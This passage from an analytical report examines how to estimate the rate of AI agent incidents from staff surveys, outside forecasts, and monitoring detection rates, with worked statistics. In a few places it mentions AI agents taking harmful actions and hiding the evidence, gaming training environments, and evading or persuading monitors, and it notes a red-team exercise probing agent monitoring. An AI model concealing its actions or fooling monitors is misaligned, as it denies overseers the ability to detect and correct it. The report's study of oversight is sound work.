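Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It considered this a minor concern and had no reason to expect strong pressure here, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But even without pressure, following up only the worrying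 answers skews the results. In a survey of incident counts, it would correct misunderstandings that led to high numbers but not those that led to zeros.

One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected in its original review that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic replied that the employee "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct this point and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, so it dropped both objections from its updated review. It kept its objections to the answer options, calibration, framing, sample size and follow-up. Recording a blank answer as zero would be the equivalent mistake in an incident survey.

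METR agreed with Anthropic that the model posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but METR relied on evidence from outside the survey. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review, so the published criticism may be milder than a fully independent reviewer's would have been. However, Anthropic made no redactions, and there is no evidence that the criticism was milder.

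### How well technical workers report on their own work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of AI tools on their work. Depending on the question, the median answer was that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven of the new survey's highest answers. It could see public results of the work for only two, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain.

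METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suspects that they knew about the earlier experiment and adjusted their answers, but they may have overcorrected or done different work. If knowing about the experiment does explain the difference, similar feedback might also help employees who estimate incidents. Before asking them how many incidents it has missed, a company could show them which past incidents it found late.

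The survey shows how hard it is to estimate an effect that nobody can observe directly, since workers had to imagine the same months without AI. An incident is a more definite event, at least for those who see it, so the survey gives little reason to expect errors of a particular size or direction in incident counts. METR also asked workers about cases in which an AI had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence, but it has not analysed those answers. They could be a better test of whether people who work with AI agents can report incidents reliably.

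### What staff know and what might distort their answers

An employee may know that the company plans to double its use of agents, or that a safeguard has stopped working. Employees can also know about sources of risk that have not yet caused an incident. For example, during a roughly month-long freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Most outsiders could learn this only after the company published it in August.

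Better knowledge of exposure may help only modestly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares harm and exposure at two points in time. In one example, it assigns a rough uncertainty factor of 2 to each estimate of harm and 1.5 to each estimate of exposure. If the four errors are independent and lognormal, the change in harm per unit of exposure is uncertain by a factor of about 3.1. Knowing both exposures exactly would reduce this only to about 2.7. Access to usage records is therefore useful, but most of the uncertainty comes from the harm estimates.

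Employees who talk to one another may also give similar answers for the same reasons. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), staff at several leading developers discuss AI risks in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. How much this affects their estimates is unknown, but the effect could be large. If n people's errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent answers:

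n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, estimates from 16 employees are worth about 1.9 independent estimates. Surveying more people at the same company would barely help, because that number cannot exceed 2 at that correlation. A few employees from each of several companies would probably be more informative than many from one, although information also seems to cross company boundaries, judging by the newspaper's account.

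Double counting can raise the total. If a security team reports four incidents and an evaluation team reports three, but two incidents appear in both reports, the correct total is five, not seven. People who maintain incident catalogues already have to deal with this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, merges multiple reports of an event into one record and gives even a campaign with many components a single record. It is a conjecture that staff surveys would have this problem too, but a plausible one if the analyst adds up answers from different teams.

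Staff could give low estimates out of loyalty to their employer or to protect the value of their company shares. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to list their shares on the stock market within a year. This is evidence of a financial incentive, but not that it affected anyone's estimates. Some employees, however, were urging executives to pause development, and they might give high estimates to strengthen their case.

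There is weak evidence that fear keeps some staff quiet. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a marketing agency's poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and people who stay silent in front of their managers may still be candid in an anonymous survey.

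Legal caution could have a similar effect. Anthropic's agreement with METR on investigating the four incidents permits employees to share confidential information, which suggests that they could not otherwise do so freely. Williams and Scurrell criticise reporting thresholds, including those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. An anonymous staff survey could include incidents below those thresholds, which is one of its main attractions, but whether employees would disclose them is untested.

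Selective participation is better documented. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey of technical workers responded, and METR paid about 70% of all participants. Companies can also be selective. Four developers shared internal information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR let them redact non-public information, and they could withdraw silently at any point before they approved what METR could publish. METR says its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the process and which redactions it challenged.

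The direction of such a bias depends on who responds. Suppose 20% of employees know of an unreported incident. They will make up 11% of respondents if they are half as likely to respond as their colleagues, and 33% if they are twice as likely, perhaps because they are worried. The analyst can limit the problem by asking everyone in a few relevant teams and reporting how many declined.

### Banks and their loss records

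Banks also have to supplement a short record with their staff's judgement when they estimate how often rare operational losses will occur. The hypothetical bank expert described earlier expected 0.5 losses a year, and the gamma distribution representing her beliefs contains as much information as a record of 3.4 losses in 6.8 years. Suppose the true rate is 0.6 a year, so that nine losses occur on average in 15 years, and the bank records all nine. Combining this record with her judgement gives an expected count of 0.57 a year, which is closer to the true rate than her original estimate.

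If the bank detects only a quarter of its losses, its record will contain 2.25 losses on average. An analyst who treats the record as complete will estimate 0.26, so adding the data makes a fairly good estimate much worse. AI developers face the same danger if they use incident records to correct their employees' judgements. The answers in this example are invented, so it is not evidence that real bank staff estimate losses accurately. It also assumes 15 comparable years, but AI agents change so quickly that a developer may not have even one.

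### Outside forecasters

Outsiders have less access to the companies but fewer ties to them. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. They answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

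If such events occur independently at a steady rate, the experts' answer implies one about every 25 years and the superforecasters' answer implies one about every 20. The chance of at least one in any single year is then just under 4% for the experts and just under 5% for the superforecasters. For both groups, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the yearly count would therefore all be zero and would reveal almost nothing about their beliefs. Asking for a probability over a long period avoids this problem.

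The institute also asked when the event would happen, if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. A steady rate would give similar figures, so the forecasters do not seem to expect the risk to be concentrated at either end of the period.

Some of the other answers show that experts will state very small probabilities if the format allows it. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than 10% of the world's population if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. Both would have fallen in the lowest category of Anthropic's survey.

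None of this shows whether outsiders or staff are more accurate, because nobody has asked both groups the same question about incidents and checked the answers. Which group is more accurate probably depends on the event. An accident that kills 50 people will rarely escape notice, though investigators may disagree about whether AI caused it. Outsiders can estimate such events without internal records, and their independence is valuable. They have much less information about how often one company's agents open files they have no permission to use.

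### When zeros and missed incidents lower an estimate together

An employee can both leave out undetected incidents and give an unjustified zero. The earlier expert's 5th and 95th percentiles for the expected count are 0.4 and 10. If she considers only detected incidents and monitoring catches one in four, her answers become 0.1 and 2.5, and she may round the 0.1 to 0. The table shows the lognormal distribution an analyst would fit in each case.

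| Incidents she considers | Lowest value used | Mean | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 (unrounded) | 3.2 | 79% |
| All | 0.01 in place of 0 | 2.9 | 40% |
| All | 0.001 in place of 0 | 5.0 | 28% |
| Detected | 0.1 (unrounded) | 0.81 | 44% |
| Detected | 0.01 in place of 0 | 0.65 | 26% |
| Detected | 0.001 in place of 0 | 0.85 | 18% |

Both errors lower the estimated chance of at least one incident. Leaving out undetected incidents also always lowers the mean. Replacing the zero with 0.01 lowers the mean further, from 0.81 to 0.65. Using 0.001 instead raises the mean from 0.81 to 0.85, which barely offsets the effect of the missed incidents.

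The analyst can correct for detection by multiplying every rate by four. With 0.01 in place of the zero, this raises the mean from 0.65 to 2.6 and the chance of at least one incident from 26% to 51%. Both are still too low because multiplying by four leaves the false zero close to zero. If the analyst instead treats the zero as a rounded answer, the detected rate is below 0.5 and the rate of all incidents is below 2, so under-detection makes a rounded zero even less informative.

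If the employee has already allowed for undetected incidents, this correction counts them twice and raises her mean from 3.2 to about 13. The analyst should therefore ask her two questions, "How many incidents will occur?" and "What share of them will the company detect?", instead of guessing whether her first estimate includes undetected incidents.

The combined effect can be greater after a quiet year. Expert A, for example, expects 2 incidents a year. Suppose the analyst mistakenly uses expert B's distribution because of her zero. If monitoring catches one incident in four and detects none that year, her expected count for the next year should be 1.78. Using the wrong distribution alone lowers this by 44%, to 1.00, and assuming full detection alone lowers it by 25%, to 1.33. Multiplying the two effects would give a 58% reduction, but together the errors lower it by 78%, to 0.40, because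 expert B's distribution shifts more when the analyst wrongly assumes that no incidents happened.

A developer can estimate its detection rate by staging harmless test incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. As a partial precedent, METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise that probed Anthropic's internal agent monitoring for weaknesses. If monitors caught 5 of 20 staged incidents, the estimate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. A detected rate of 0.5 incidents a year would then imply a total rate of between 1 and almost 6 a year. The total could be higher still, because an agent that hides its actions or persuades a monitor that they are harmless may be harder to catch than a staged incident.
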